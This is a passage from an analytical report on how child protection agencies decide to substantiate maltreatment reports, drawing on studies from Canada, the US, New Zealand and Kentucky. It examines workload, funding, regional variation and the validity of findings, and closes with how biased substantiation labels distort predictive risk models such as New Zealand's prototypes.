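*A Multilevel Examination of Whether Child Welfare Worker Characteristics Predict the Substantiation* (Lwin, Fallon and colleagues, 2022) measured workload directly, using a 2008 Canadian survey in which caseworkers described both an investigation and themselves. The final model covered 4,327 children and 567 workers. The odds of substantiating were 0.59 times as high for workers with more than 13 active cases as for workers with fewer (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.83). Workers in the survey substantiated 56% of allegations overall. If workers with lighter caseloads substantiated at that rate, an odds ratio of 0.59 would mean a rate of about 43% for those with heavier caseloads.

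This large effect is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Caseload had no detectable relationship with substantiation until the researchers adjusted for other features of the case and the worker. They also tested cutoffs of nine and 18 cases, and neither was significant in the final model, which is odd if workload has a steady effect. The paper reports that workers with more than two years' experience were an exception to the pattern and substantiated more often if they had ten or more cases. But the coefficients in its table, read with the coding the paper gives, imply the reverse, so this exception is hard to interpret.

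One likely bias would hide the caseload effect. If substantiated cases stay open longer, workers who substantiate often will build up larger caseloads, and busy workers will look more likely to substantiate than they are. The facts of the case mattered much more than the caseload. When a worker recorded a parental risk factor such as drug use or a mental health problem, the odds of substantiation were more than five times as high. Differences between workers accounted for about a quarter of the variation in substantiation. That figure includes differences between their agencies, because the model had no separate level for the agency, and differences in the cases they handled.

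American data show a similar pattern. Font and Maguire-Jack (2021), in *The Organizational Context of Substantiation in Child Protective Services Cases*, modelled substantiation rates in counties across the country and found that workload, the standard of evidence and the alternatives to a standard investigation all predicted them. Lwin and colleagues, citing this study, report that heavier workloads were associated with lower rates. These conditions affected neglect and physical abuse more than sexual abuse, which makes sense if they matter mainly where caseworkers have room for judgement. However, county rates can't by themselves show that workload lowers substantiation, because a county that receives many weak reports will have busy caseworkers and a low rate even if workload never affects a decision.

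Heavy workloads could plausibly reduce substantiation in two ways. Lwin and colleagues suggest that busy workers cannot investigate in depth and so collect too little evidence to substantiate. Busy agencies may also respond late, after some evidence has disappeared. In a student thesis at Fresno State, Orozco found lower odds of substantiation when the agency responded late, which fits this explanation, but agencies also respond more slowly to reports that seem less serious.

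The other reason is rationing. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making* (Gibbs, Coughlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of decisions about neglect, nine of which covered stress. One social worker said that high workloads meant they "only have time to take the most in need", and that colleagues turned away borderline neglect referrals several times before anyone acted. Other studies described workers who became desensitised and began to see neglect as normal. The evidence was consistent, but much of it was workers' own accounts, and it often concerned the decision to intervene, which may not match the decision to substantiate.

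Overloaded workers might instead substantiate defensively, since they will probably get into less trouble for a mistaken finding than for missing a child in danger. The evidence for this is indirect. In the Canadian survey, workers with two years' experience or less substantiated somewhat more often, and Lwin and colleagues think they may have been more cautious. In two of the three vignette studies of experience that Gibbs and colleagues reviewed, more experienced workers set a higher threshold. Heavy workloads also make it harder to keep experienced staff, so the workers who stay could make fewer findings while the replacements for those who leave substantiate more readily. Most of the evidence suggests that the net effect of overload is fewer findings, but that evidence comes from a handful of observational studies, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

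### Federal money and the repeat-maltreatment measure

None of the main federal funding streams pays an agency for each finding. The largest stream dedicated to child welfare, Title IV-E of the Social Security Act, reimburses states for part of the cost of foster care for eligible children, without a cap. Eligibility depends on the family's income and on a court decision or a voluntary placement agreement, and does not require an agency's finding. Since the Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018, states can also use Title IV-E money for approved services, such as drug treatment and parenting programmes, for children at imminent risk of entering foster care. Title IV-B provides smaller, capped grants for family services, and CAPTA grants are smaller still. States also spend part of their general federal welfare and social services grants on child protection.

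Federal funding rules could affect substantiation indirectly. Federal reimbursement for foster care rises with the number of eligible children, while most federal money for helping families at home does not rise with need. An agency short of money may therefore find it easier to pay for a placement than for a year of support at home. If it removes a child, it has a reason to substantiate an allegation. Keddell notes that New Zealand's agency was likely to substantiate a newborn's case when it wanted to remove the baby at birth.

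The documented effect of funding is on removal. Font and Maguire-Jack (2015) found that children were more likely to enter foster care if the agency had lost at least 25% of its funding in the previous 12 months, but did not report the same link for substantiation. Gibbs and colleagues describe a related change in England, where state funding for early help fell by £1.9 billion between 2010–11 and 2020–21, and agencies moved towards intervening later and focusing on high-risk families.

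Performance targets create a more direct incentive not to substantiate repeat reports. The federal measure of repeat maltreatment counts only children whom the agency classifies as victims, so an unsubstantiated second report does not worsen the agency's score. States that miss federal standards must carry out improvement plans, and the federal government can withhold money if they fail to do so.

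An agency could lower its rate of repeat maltreatment findings without making any child safer. Suppose it substantiates maltreatment of 1,000 children in one year and substantiates new reports about 100 of them within the next, a repeat rate of 10%. It then becomes stricter, so that each case it would previously have substantiated has an 80% chance of a finding. Of the 800 children who now have a first finding, 80 would have had a second under the old practice, but only 64 do now, so the repeat rate falls to 8%. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because cases that met the stricter test would tend to be more serious and perhaps more likely to recur.

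This incentive follows from the arithmetic, but evidence that agencies have responded to it is lacking. Researchers also use the measure to judge agencies. Maguire-Jack and Font (2014), in *Predicting recurrent maltreatment among high-risk families*, call recurrence an easily measured indicator of whether agencies keep reported children safe. In one study that Gibbs and colleagues reviewed, social workers described a more ordinary effect of targets, complaining that managers cared more about meeting deadlines than about the quality of neglect assessments. Hurried assessments would tend to produce less evidence and so fewer findings.

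### After a publicised death

A child's death that attracts national coverage seems to push decisions the other way, toward intervention. Gibbs and colleagues found five studies of media influence on decisions about neglect, and concluded that thresholds for intervention fell after high-profile neglect cases. In two of the studies, researchers observed social workers at work and saw practice become more defensive after such deaths. In others, social workers told interviewers that press coverage affected their thresholds. None of this evidence shows how many extra findings follow.

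A rise in substantiated cases would also be easy to misread. Publicity makes neighbours and teachers more likely to call, so agencies receive more weak reports along with the serious ones, and caseworkers become busier. The number of substantiated cases could rise even as the share of investigations that end in substantiation fell.

### One law, different rates in New Zealand

American comparisons nearly always mix the effects of local practice with those of state law. This is much less of a problem in New Zealand, where a single national agency, Child, Youth and Family, investigated reports throughout the country in the years Keddell studied. She was responding to a proposal to predict substantiation for individual children, and she used the agency's figures to examine how consistent its findings were. Her regional rates compare the number of children with a substantiated finding to the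 number of notifications (New Zealand's term for reports) that the agency had judged to need further action.

| Region | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Midlands (Bay of Plenty) | 51% | 50% |
| Counties/Manukau | 46% | 45% |
| Te Tai Tokerau | 42% | 36% |
| Greater Wellington | 33% | 35% |
| Central (lower North Island) | 31% | 30% |
| Southern | 31% | 31% |
| Canterbury | 26% | 26% |

Chance cannot explain the difference between Midlands and Canterbury. Each had more than 4,500 of these notifications in 2014, which limits random error in either rate to about 1.5 percentage points. Individual offices varied even more, from 16.2% of notifications in Timaru to 54.1% in Taumarunui, but this range is weaker evidence than the regional gap because small offices have erratic rates and any long list of offices will include some very high and very low values.

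Differences between cases could explain part of the gap between Midlands and Canterbury. If every office substantiated 70% of strong cases and 15% of weak ones (both figures are invented), Midlands' 50% rate would imply that about 64% of its cases were strong, and Canterbury's 26% would imply about 20%. A threefold difference in the share of strong cases is a lot to expect between two large regions, especially since staff had already set aside the notifications that needed no action. It is possible, though, because people in different places report different things.

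Keddell's local figures show how reporting habits could affect substantiation rates. In Wairoa, people notified the agency about 11.3% of all children in 2014, and it substantiated 18% of those notifications. In Ōtara, they notified it about only 4.7%, and it substantiated 45.3%. Yet the share of all children with a finding was almost the same, at 2.0% in Wairoa and 2.1% in Ōtara. If people in Wairoa report minor worries more readily, its office could have a low substantiation rate without applying a stricter standard. This explanation doesn't fit Clendon, where people notified the agency about 9.4% of children and it still substantiated 37.6% of the notifications.

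Keddell thinks local thresholds and practices explain the regional differences better than differences between cases do. She points out that most regional rates hardly changed in four years, but poverty and reporting habits also change slowly. Her stronger evidence comes from other researchers, who controlled for the family's history of benefits and child protection and found that the office still helped to predict substantiation. Those records contain little about how severe a particular incident was, so differences between cases may still account for some of the office's effect.

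A sudden national change in findings is harder to attribute to families. Notifications from outside the agency held steady between the nine months to March 2014 and the same months a year later, but findings of emotional abuse fell by 21%, from 7,992 to 6,326, and findings of neglect fell by 23%, from 3,510 to 2,695. Findings of other types of abuse stayed roughly constant. Keddell infers that staff had begun to apply different criteria to emotional abuse and neglect, the two most ambiguous categories. Numbers dropped at every stage after notification, so some of the change probably came from earlier decisions about which reports to pursue.

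Keddell describes an experiment in which Davidson-Arad and Benbenishty surveyed social workers' values and divided them into those more and less favourable to removing children from their parents. Both groups then read the same written cases, and their values predicted whether they recommended substantiation. This shows that some disagreement remains even when everyone has the same facts. The size of the effect may differ in an office, where social workers have supervisors and their decisions have real consequences.

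*Networked Decisions*, a qualitative study of child protection sites, attributes differences in their thresholds to managers' views of which cases the agency should accept, and to each site's workload, resources, size and commitment to keeping families together. Staff also believed that social inequality between areas caused the differences in workload. If they are right, poverty affects findings both through what happens to children and through how busy their caseworkers are, and no analysis can completely separate the effects of a case's facts from those of the office that handles it.

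British research by Bywaters and colleagues, which Keddell also describes, compared equally poor neighbourhoods. Children had much more contact with child protection if the surrounding area was wealthier than if it was similarly poor. One explanation is that an authority with fewer poor families can respond to a larger share of them. Together, this evidence suggests that differences between cases explain some, perhaps much, of New Zealand's regional gap, but that local practice also explains some of it.

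### Kentucky and the decision before an investigation

Local practice also affects which reports reach a caseworker. Limited resources make these early decisions difficult, according to *Factors associated with the decision to investigate child protective services referrals*, a systematic review by Damman, Johnson‐Motoyama and colleagues. Kentucky screened in 44,353 (49%) of the 91,234 referrals it received in 2024, according to the Child Welfare League of America's factsheet *Kentucky 2026* (2026).

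In Jefferson County, which includes Louisville, staff accepted only 24.7% of 19,372 reports in the 2024 state fiscal year and eventually substantiated 15% of the accepted reports, according to *Understanding Overreporting in Public Schools* (2025), by the advocacy group Kentucky Youth Advocates. Fewer than 4% of all reports were therefore substantiated. The rest of Kentucky accepted about 55% of its reports, if the county and state figures are comparable. That is uncertain because they cover slightly different 12-month periods. Callers in Louisville may report weaker cases, or staff there may apply the criteria more strictly. In either case, a report there was much less likely to lead to an investigation.

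A later review by the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (October 8, 2026), describes how hotline staff enter allegations into a structured tool, get a preliminary decision and may consult others before making a final one. It also discusses three common criticisms: the screening criteria are narrower than state law, the process does not link repeated reports, and neglect screening does not distinguish poverty from neglect.

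These criticisms imply errors in opposite directions. If the criteria are narrower than the law, staff will screen out some conduct that legally counts as maltreatment, so it can't be substantiated. If nobody links repeated reports, chronic neglect can look like a series of incidents that are each too minor to investigate. But if poverty is treated as neglect, caseworkers will visit families who mainly need money, and some of those families may end up with a finding of maltreatment.

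*Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026) reports that dozens of Kentucky children die or nearly die each year after the state has screened out an earlier report about them. The state screened out nearly 47,000 reports in 2024 alone, so these cases alone don't establish that its threshold for accepting reports is too high. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes one of the children. A caller worried that the girl had suffered infections and that nobody was bathing her properly, but the agency screened the report out. A year later, in November 2023, first responders found the eight-year-old close to death and weighing 22 pounds.

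With a two-year label like Maya's, that first call would be labeled 1 if the agency substantiated neglect after the emergency. If her condition had stayed just short of an emergency and nobody had called again, the call would have stayed 0. Ladd published the two articles on November 30 and December 1, 2026. If the coverage makes Kentucky's staff more cautious, as publicity seems to have done elsewhere, they will investigate more calls like that one in 2027, and more of those calls will enter the state's data as 1s.

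## How well a substantiated finding tracks real maltreatment

If the same report can end differently in two offices, a single finding may be weaker evidence of what happened to the child than it seems. A finding is reliable if another caseworker with the same information would also reach it, and valid if it matches what happened to the child.

Caseworkers can all agree on a finding and still be wrong. If Maya's aunt had falsely told the investigator that she stayed with the children that night, ten caseworkers reading the file would probably all mark the report unsubstantiated and miss the neglect. But when two caseworkers apply the same law to the same facts and reach opposite findings, one of them must be wrong. If pairs of caseworkers agree on 80% of cases, their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 90%, since at best both are right about the cases they agree on and one is right about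 each of the rest.

### When several people judge the same case

*A comparative study on decision making in child protection* (2015) gave 828 practitioners in Israel, the Netherlands, Northern Ireland and Spain the same three-page description of a family. In it, a teacher had seen worrying marks and earlier injuries on Dana, a seven-year-old who had unexplained outbursts of rage and refused to answer questions at school. The practitioners rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Dana had suffered each of five types of maltreatment at home.

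The practitioners agreed most about emotional neglect. The researchers divided them into eight groups by country and by attitude to removing children, and the group averages ranged from 4.39 to 4.70. For physical abuse, the averages were lower, from 3.25 to 3.84, and opinions within each group varied more. Many practitioners must have chosen the midpoint or below, while others who had read the same pages were fairly sure that Dana had suffered physical abuse. Across the four countries, 11% recommended that a social worker help the family without extra services, 52% recommended extra services and 37% recommended foster care.

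These ratings can't be converted into an agreement rate for real findings, and the samples were not random. But national law can't explain all the disagreement, because within Spain alone, 22% of practitioners wanted no extra services while 53% wanted foster care.

Clearer rules can reduce disagreement about substantiation. In *Creating and Field-Testing Child Maltreatment Definitions*, Slep and Heyman (2006) noted that research had consistently found substantiation decisions unreliable at best. They wrote explicit definitions and procedures, tested them at five field sites and compared the sites' decisions with those of expert reviewers. Agreement was very high for every form of maltreatment and substantially better than before. This suggests that much of the unreliability comes from vague criteria, which an agency can change. But agreement with an expert doesn't show that a finding is correct,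 because the expert could also have believed Maya's aunt.

### Harm and proof

A caseworker may also believe that a child was harmed and still record no finding. *Substantiation*, a set of conference slides by Drake, Fuller and colleagues (2010), explains this with a "harm/evidence" model, in which a report is substantiated only if both the harm and the evidence pass a threshold. The case of a child who has bruises shaped like a belt buckle, and whose father admits hitting her, passes both. When a second child dies in a family with a history of neglect and the diagnosis is "possible" sudden infant death syndrome, the harm is extreme, but the evidence may be too weak for a finding. An unsubstantiated case can therefore easily be more serious than a substantiated one.

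Cross and Casanueva tested the model on a national survey in which caseworkers had rated the harm and the evidence in their own cases. The model matched the finding for 85 of every 100 children, and the evidence rating predicted the finding better than the harm rating did. In nine of every 100 cases, the caseworker judged that the child had suffered moderate to severe harm but did not substantiate. The caseworker considered the evidence insufficient in five of those nine cases and sufficient in the other four.

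That leaves 11 mismatches, in which caseworkers must have substantiated despite rating the harm or the evidence below the threshold. Some of these findings were probably proper, since the law in many states covers serious risk as well as actual harm. The same caseworkers made both the ratings and the findings, and they may have rated cases to fit their decisions. If so, the true match between harm, evidence and findings is below 85%.

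### Children with and without a finding, years later

Researchers usually cannot find out what happened in a home, so they test the validity of substantiation indirectly. If agencies substantiate reports about maltreated children and not reports about other children, the two groups should fare differently later.

In *Defining Maltreatment according to Substantiation: Distinction without a Difference?*, Hussey, Marshall and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 806 children at four American sites. They compared children whose reports between the ages of four and eight were substantiated with those whose reports were not. At age eight, the groups' average scores did not differ significantly on any of ten behavioural and developmental measures, before or after adjustment for earlier functioning, earlier maltreatment and family background. A real difference could have been too small to reach significance,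 and these were high-risk children, so the researchers called for a repeat with a nationally representative sample.

Olson, Felt and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of contamination bias when replicating maltreatment effects on child behavior*, analysed 4,000 children from a national survey of families investigated by child protection agencies. Of these children, 2,437 had a substantiated report. Three years later, caregivers rated the children's behaviour on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. After the researchers balanced the groups on age, sex, race and caregiver education, children with a substantiated report scored 0.28 points higher than those without one for outward problems such as aggression (95% confidence interval −1.39 to 1.94) and 0.27 points higher for inward problems such as anxiety (−1.33 to 1.87). These intervals make a gap of more than about two points unlikely.

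Kohl, Jonson-Reid and Drake (2009), in *Time to Leave Substantiation Behind*, compared later contact with child protection instead. They used an earlier round of the same survey, covering investigations in 1999 and 2000. According to slides by Drake and colleagues, the sample was 1,820 children who had no known earlier reports, had stayed at home after the investigation and had data on every outcome.

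| Later event | Report substantiated | Report unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Any new report | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| New substantiated report | 8.1% | 4.5% |
| Foster care | 5.3% | 3.7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Family poverty and a child's developmental problems each roughly doubled the chance of a new report, so both predicted a new report better than substantiation did. Kohl and colleagues concluded that agencies should stop tying services to substantiation.

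The table supports that conclusion less strongly than the title implies. Children with a finding were almost twice as likely to have a later one, but the difference was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute in their slides to the sample size. They also left out children removed after the first investigation, who probably included many of the most serious substantiated cases. *Substantiation and Recidivism*, a Missouri study of about 60,000 children by Drake, Jonson-Reid and colleagues, found no difference in new reports but moderate differences in new findings and foster care.

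These last two outcomes depend on agency decisions, which complicates the comparison. Among children in the national sample who were reported again, about 53% of those with an earlier finding had a later one, compared with 25% of those without an earlier finding (8.1 out of 15.3 and 4.5 out of 18.0). The children with an earlier finding may have had more serious later cases. But an office that substantiates readily also tends to do so both times, and a caseworker who sees an earlier finding in the file may be quicker to make another.

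The main evidence on the other side is Fuller and Nieto's *Substantiation and Maltreatment Rereporting* (2009), which studied 188,471 Illinois children first investigated between 1999 and 2004. It used propensity score matching to pair children with and without a substantiated finding who were alike in age, region, type of allegation, source of the report and other recorded characteristics. The children with a finding were significantly more likely to be reported again within 12 months. A sample this large can detect small differences, so the result shows that substantiation carries some information about later reports, but not necessarily much.

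### Could services be hiding a difference?

Children with a substantiated finding may do no worse later than children without one because the finding got them help. In the University of Illinois School of Social Work figures given earlier, families were twice as likely to receive services after a substantiated report (60% against 30%). If services work, they would narrow any gap in later outcomes between the groups.

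Suppose that, without services, 30% of children with a finding and 25% of those without one would be harmed again, and that services halve the risk for any family that gets them. The rates then fall to 21.0% and 21.3%, and the difference almost disappears. But if the starting risks were 40% and 25%, the same services would leave rates of about 28% and 21%. To close that gap, services would have to prevent 91% of the harm in the families they reached. Effective services could therefore hide a modest difference between the groups but probably not a large one.

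The Illinois result fits this explanation. Fuller and Nieto found a difference after excluding families whose cases the agency had opened for services or foster care, while Kohl and colleagues, who kept families receiving help at home, found none. The two studies also differ in place, size and length of follow-up, so services may not be the reason their results differ. *Referral Patterns and Service Provision in Child Protective Services* (Holbrook, 2019), a dissertation using national records on 3.7 million children, found that services partly accounted for the link between a finding in 2011 and further reports, findings and time in foster care over the five years studied. This doesn't establish that services prevented harm, because agencies direct them to families in more trouble.

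A supplementary analysis by Olson and colleagues makes a large hidden difference less likely. It also controlled for services that children and caregivers were receiving around the time of the first interview, along with income, domestic violence, substance dependence and other characteristics. The gap in behaviour between children with and without a finding stayed close to zero, although these controls would not account for help that began later.

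Families who received services do not return to the agency less often. *Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* followed cases in 35 states for three years and found that 37.6% of people who received services were reported again, compared with 29.8% of those who did not. The served families were probably already at higher risk, so the comparison can't measure the effect of services. They also meet more professionals who might report them, but re-reports unique to mental-health and social-service sources were uncommon in both groups (9.0% and 7.4%).

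A more basic objection is that later outcomes are an insensitive test of past maltreatment. Holbrook cites research in which adults with one childhood report did not differ significantly from adults with none in substance use or in maltreating children themselves. If similar outcomes proved similar maltreatment, children who were never reported would also have to count as maltreated. Poverty and earlier difficulties can shape a child's behaviour so strongly that the effect of one incident is hard to see. The outcome studies are good evidence that a finding does little to predict how a child will fare, but much weaker evidence that caseworkers were wrong about what had already happened.

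### What caregivers and children report

Asking the family is a more direct way to check for past maltreatment. Olson and colleagues found that a caregiver had reported some maltreatment for 1,503 of the 1,563 children (96%) in their sample whose reports were not substantiated. Taken at face value, this would mean that almost every child with a substantiation label of 0 had been maltreated.

But caregivers reported maltreatment just as often when the agency had made a finding. They reported it for 1,851 of the 1,927 children with a finding and usable answers, which is also 96%. A measure that is positive for nearly everyone in both groups can't show which findings were right. A child was counted if the caregiver gave even one positive answer about psychological, physical or sexual maltreatment or neglect at any of three interviews over three years. The maltreatment could therefore have happened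 after the investigation closed, and much of it might not have met a state's legal definition.

The researchers then compared the children who had a finding with the 60 who had neither a finding nor a caregiver report. This time the difference was large, with the children who had a finding scoring 8.7 points higher for outward problems and about 10 points higher for inward ones. Children with only a caregiver report scored almost the same as those with a finding. The researchers conclude that studies miss the effects of maltreatment when they treat children without a substantiated finding as unharmed.

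That is plausible, but it depends heavily on those 60 children, who after weighting provided about as much statistical information as 17. They were younger on average than the children with a finding (2.9 years against 4.1), and the same caregivers described both the maltreatment and the behaviour. A guarded parent who denies mistreating a child may also play down the child's tantrums, which would produce a group with few reported problems even if maltreatment had no effect.

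Family members also often contradict each other about maltreatment. *The Prevalence, Predictors, and Health Consequences of Disagreement in Reports* (Dunn, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) used an English birth cohort in which parents answered questions repeatedly until their child was nine, and the children answered questions about the same period at 22. Of the 538 who recalled any physical maltreatment by an adult in the family, only 54 had a parent who had reported it.

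The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Parents and children gave matching answers about physical maltreatment in 75.0% of the 2,373 families, mostly because both said it had not happened. Given how rarely either said yes, chance alone would produce about 73.6% agreement. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was therefore only 0.05. For emotional maltreatment it was 0.08. Kappa can be misleadingly low when an event is rare, but a version that corrects for this was still far from perfect, at 0.50 for physical and 0.27 for emotional maltreatment. Caregivers' answers are therefore a poor standard for judging a caseworker's finding.

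### Maltreatment that never reaches a finding

No single source is accurate, but researchers can look for maltreatment outside agency files and compare the totals. The federal government's national incidence studies do this by asking professionals who regularly work with children about harm they have observed. *Psychometric Evidence for Indirect Assessment of Child Abuse Risk* (Rodriguez and Silvia, 2022) reports that the most recent of these studies put the rate of physical abuse at 2.5 times the substantiated rate. Dutch research gave similar results.

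On that estimate, at most 40% of physical abuse leads to a finding, even if every finding is correct. Some of the gap may arise because the study and the states define abuse differently. But professionals can count only the harm they see, so the true share with a finding could be lower than 40%.

Rodriguez and Silvia cite American telephone surveys about physical injury in the previous year, which suggest far higher rates than the incidence study. They also cite a World Health Organization estimate that as many as 18% of American children have suffered physical abuse. The 18% isn't an annual rate, so comparing it with a single year's findings would exaggerate how much agencies miss.

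Surveys also miss maltreatment that records capture. Holbrook describes a study by Widom and Morris in which only 41% to 67% of women with documented childhood sexual abuse reported it about 20 years later. *Identification of child maltreatment using prospective and self-report methodologies* (2008), by Shaffer, Huston and Egeland, followed 170 people from birth to age 19. The researchers combined caregiver interviews, child protection and medical records, and direct observation at 16 points in childhood, then asked the participants at 19. Of those identified as maltreated, 41% appeared only in the information gathered during childhood, 14% only in their own later accounts and 45% in both. The childhood information missed only that 14%, but no agency monitors families as closely as the study did.

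If many maltreated children have no substantiated finding, parents with and without a finding may not be very different. Rodriguez and Silvia compared 38 Alabama mothers with a substantiated finding to 76 with no documented history of maltreating a child, matched on race, income, education, public assistance and age. The mothers completed questionnaires and simulated parenting tasks, such as trying to leave a shop while a child has a tantrum. The groups differed significantly on only one measure, an inventory designed to identify parents at high risk of abusing a child. With 38 mothers in one group, the study could have missed moderate differences on the other measures.

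### The case for trusting a finding

Most of this evidence is against treating "unsubstantiated" as "not maltreated". It is much less informative about whether positive findings are correct. In *Unraveling "unsubstantiated"*, Drake objects to critics who treat low substantiation rates as proof that agencies are investigating needless reports, when many unsubstantiated reports may only be unproved.

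Some research separates these possibilities. Trocmé, Knoke and colleagues (2009), in *Differentiating Between Substantiated, Suspected, and Unsubstantiated Maltreatment in Canada*, used national data with a middle category for suspected but unconfirmed maltreatment. King, Trocmé and Thatte (2003), in *Substantiation as a Multitier Process*, also used three levels to analyse 7,263 incidents from the American incidence study of 1993. A yes-or-no label codes both suspected cases and malicious calls as 0.

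If the 0s include many maltreated children, the two groups could have similar outcomes even when nearly all the 1s are right. Fuller and Nieto defend substantiation partly on this ground. A researcher who needs a sample of maltreated children can reasonably leave out unsubstantiated cases, even though this loses some maltreated children, because including those cases might add children who were never maltreated. That defence works for a study of confirmed cases but is weaker for a predictive model, which also learns from the 0s.

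The defence is probably strongest for physical and sexual abuse. An X-ray or a confession can settle whether someone broke a child's arm, while a finding of neglect often depends on a judgement about how much supervision or food is enough. The earlier evidence from American counties and New Zealand is consistent with this, since findings of neglect shifted more with local practice than findings of sexual abuse did.

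But physical evidence can be ambiguous too. In the four-country experiment, practitioners were less sure that Dana had suffered physical abuse than that she had suffered emotional neglect, despite the marks on her body. A bruise shows that a child was injured, but not who caused the injury or how. No study described here directly compares the accuracy of findings across types of maltreatment, so their greater accuracy for physical and sexual abuse is a reasonable inference, not an established result. The estimate that findings cover at most 40% of cases is also for physical abuse, so even for that type, a label of 0 is weak evidence that a child was safe.

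A substantiated finding may be more informative when a second source supports it. Olson and colleagues describe earlier research in which they compared confirmed records with self-reports. Children whose maltreatment appeared in both sources had significantly more behaviour problems than children with it in neither. Children with only a confirmed record or only a self-report did not.

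## What a model learns from a label that varies

Whether a child gets a substantiated finding of maltreatment depends partly on state law, local practice and the caseworker's workload, and many maltreated children never get one. Training a model on these findings cannot correct for this, so anything that consistently affects findings can also affect the model's scores. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors in the findings are random or follow a pattern.

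### Two counties with the same amount of harm

The earlier formula for the chance of a finding can be split into three steps: a report, an investigation and a decision to substantiate. The share of a county's children with a label of 1 is then:

label rate = (M × R × I × S) + ((1 − M) × r × i × s)

M is the share of children who suffer maltreatment. For a maltreated child, R is the chance of being reported, I is the chance that a report is investigated, and S is the chance that an investigation leads to a finding of maltreatment. The same chances for other children are r, i and s.

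Suppose two counties each have 10,000 children, of whom 1,000 suffer maltreatment. In both, 40% of maltreated children (R × I) and 4% of other children (r × i) are reported and investigated, so each agency investigates 400 maltreated children and 360 others. The counties differ only in how often caseworkers substantiate the cases they investigate. Caseworkers in County A substantiate 70% of the real cases and 30% of the mistaken ones. Caseworkers in County B want stronger evidence and substantiate 40% and 5%, respectively.

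| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 280 | 160 |
| Mistaken findings | 108 | 18 |
| Total labels of 1 | 388 | 178 |
| Share of findings that are correct | 72% | 90% |
| Share of maltreated children with a finding | 28% | 16% |

If an analyst pooled these records and used the county as a predictor, the average score would be 3.9% in County A and 1.8% in County B. County A's children would appear to be at 2.2 times the risk of County B's, although maltreatment is equally common in both counties.

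County B's findings are right more often, but its 0s include 840 maltreated children, compared with 720 in County A.

### Errors that blur and errors that shift

Take County A alone, and suppose that every maltreated child there has the same 28% chance of a finding and every other child has the same 1.2% chance (108 of 9,000). The errors are then random with respect to a family's recorded characteristics. A child whose real risk of maltreatment is 2% would score about 1.7%, one at 10% would score 3.9%, and one at 50% would score 14.6%. The higher scores are much too low and the scores are too close together, but the children are still in the right order. The analyst mainly needs more records to estimate the weights well.

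Random errors also make a good model look worse than it is. A model that identified exactly which children in County A had suffered maltreatment would have an AUC of only 0.82 when measured against the county's findings, because over a quarter of the 1s are mistaken and 720 maltreated children have a 0. In County B the same model would reach 0.91. A model that perfectly predicted which children the agency would investigate, with no other information, would have an even higher AUC in County A, 0.98. A high AUC can therefore mean that a model is good at predicting what the agency does.

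A child in County A with a real risk of 10% scores 3.9%, but a child in County B with a real risk of 20% scores only 3.4%. The child in County B would need a real risk of about 23% to score 3.9%. If one agency served both counties and offered help to the children with the highest scores, it would help the child in County A first, despite that child's lower real risk. Yet including the county would improve the model's results when it is tested against the findings.

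*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) studies this problem in criminal justice, where a model meant to predict reoffending must be trained on rearrests. It cites earlier research showing that a model can predict the proxy well and the true outcome badly if the errors are not random. It derives conditions under which leaving out a predictor is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome.

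Without the county as a predictor, the average child in each of the two counties would score 2.8%, which correctly treats them as equally at risk. But if County A really had twice as much maltreatment, leaving the county out would discard useful information, and the analyst can't tell from the findings alone which is the case. Other predictors that differ between the counties, such as housing type, could also bring back the gap in scores.

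### New Zealand's two prototypes

In 2012 the New Zealand government proposed using predictive models to find young children at risk of maltreatment and offer their families help before it occurred. Researchers built two prototypes, both using substantiation as the outcome label.

Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013) described the first in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*. They linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006 whose families had received public benefits before the child turned two. The label was a substantiated finding of any type by age five. They began with 224 predictors and kept 132, including the caregiver's age and time on benefits, a partner's criminal record and earlier findings about the child. The model produced a new score whenever a family started a benefit, switched to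 another type or reported a change of caregiver. Its AUC on held-out records was 0.76.

The second prototype covered about 94% of births. *The feasibility of using predictive risk modelling to identify new-born children* (2014), a government study, added birth registrations and parents' criminal sentences to the benefit and child protection records. It used findings by age two as the label, and the AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.89 depending on the year of birth. The researchers then applied the model they had built on children born in 2010 to 62,273 children born in 2007 and followed those children's records to age five. They later published the work in a journal as *Predictive Modeling*.

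| Children with a finding by age five | First prototype (families on benefits) | Second prototype (nearly all births) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | – | 42.2% |
| Top 5% | – | 30.5% |
| Top 10% | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| Next 10% | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| All children | 13.3% | 4.8% |

The second prototype separated children better than the first. Its top tenth had 5.3 times the average rate of findings, compared with 3.6 times in the first. Keddell describes the fall from 48% to 25.5% in the top tenth as a loss of accuracy, but findings were much rarer in the second group overall. Part of the second model's advantage probably came from including many families with no sign of trouble, who are easy to rank low. The first model's figures may be slightly inflated because they include the records used to fit it.

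Even so, judged by findings, the second model would have been wrong about most of the children it picked out. Of the 3,114 children in the top 5%, 2,163 had no finding by age five. The group also included only 31.6% of all the children with a finding. Some of the 2,163 were probably maltreated, but nobody substantiated it. According to the feasibility study, nobody can measure the models' true accuracy, because so much abuse and neglect goes undetected.

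Vaithianathan and colleagues compared their model's accuracy to that of mammography for breast cancer. The comparison is fair for the AUC, but doctors can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, and child protection has no equivalent. The label also combined different kinds of maltreatment. Findings of emotional abuse followed 10.6% of the periods on benefits that the model scored, findings of neglect 6.4%, and findings of physical or sexual abuse only 1.9%. The model was therefore mostly predicting emotional abuse and neglect, the two categories in which New Zealand's findings later fell by more than a fifth in a single year.

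### What the site office was predicting

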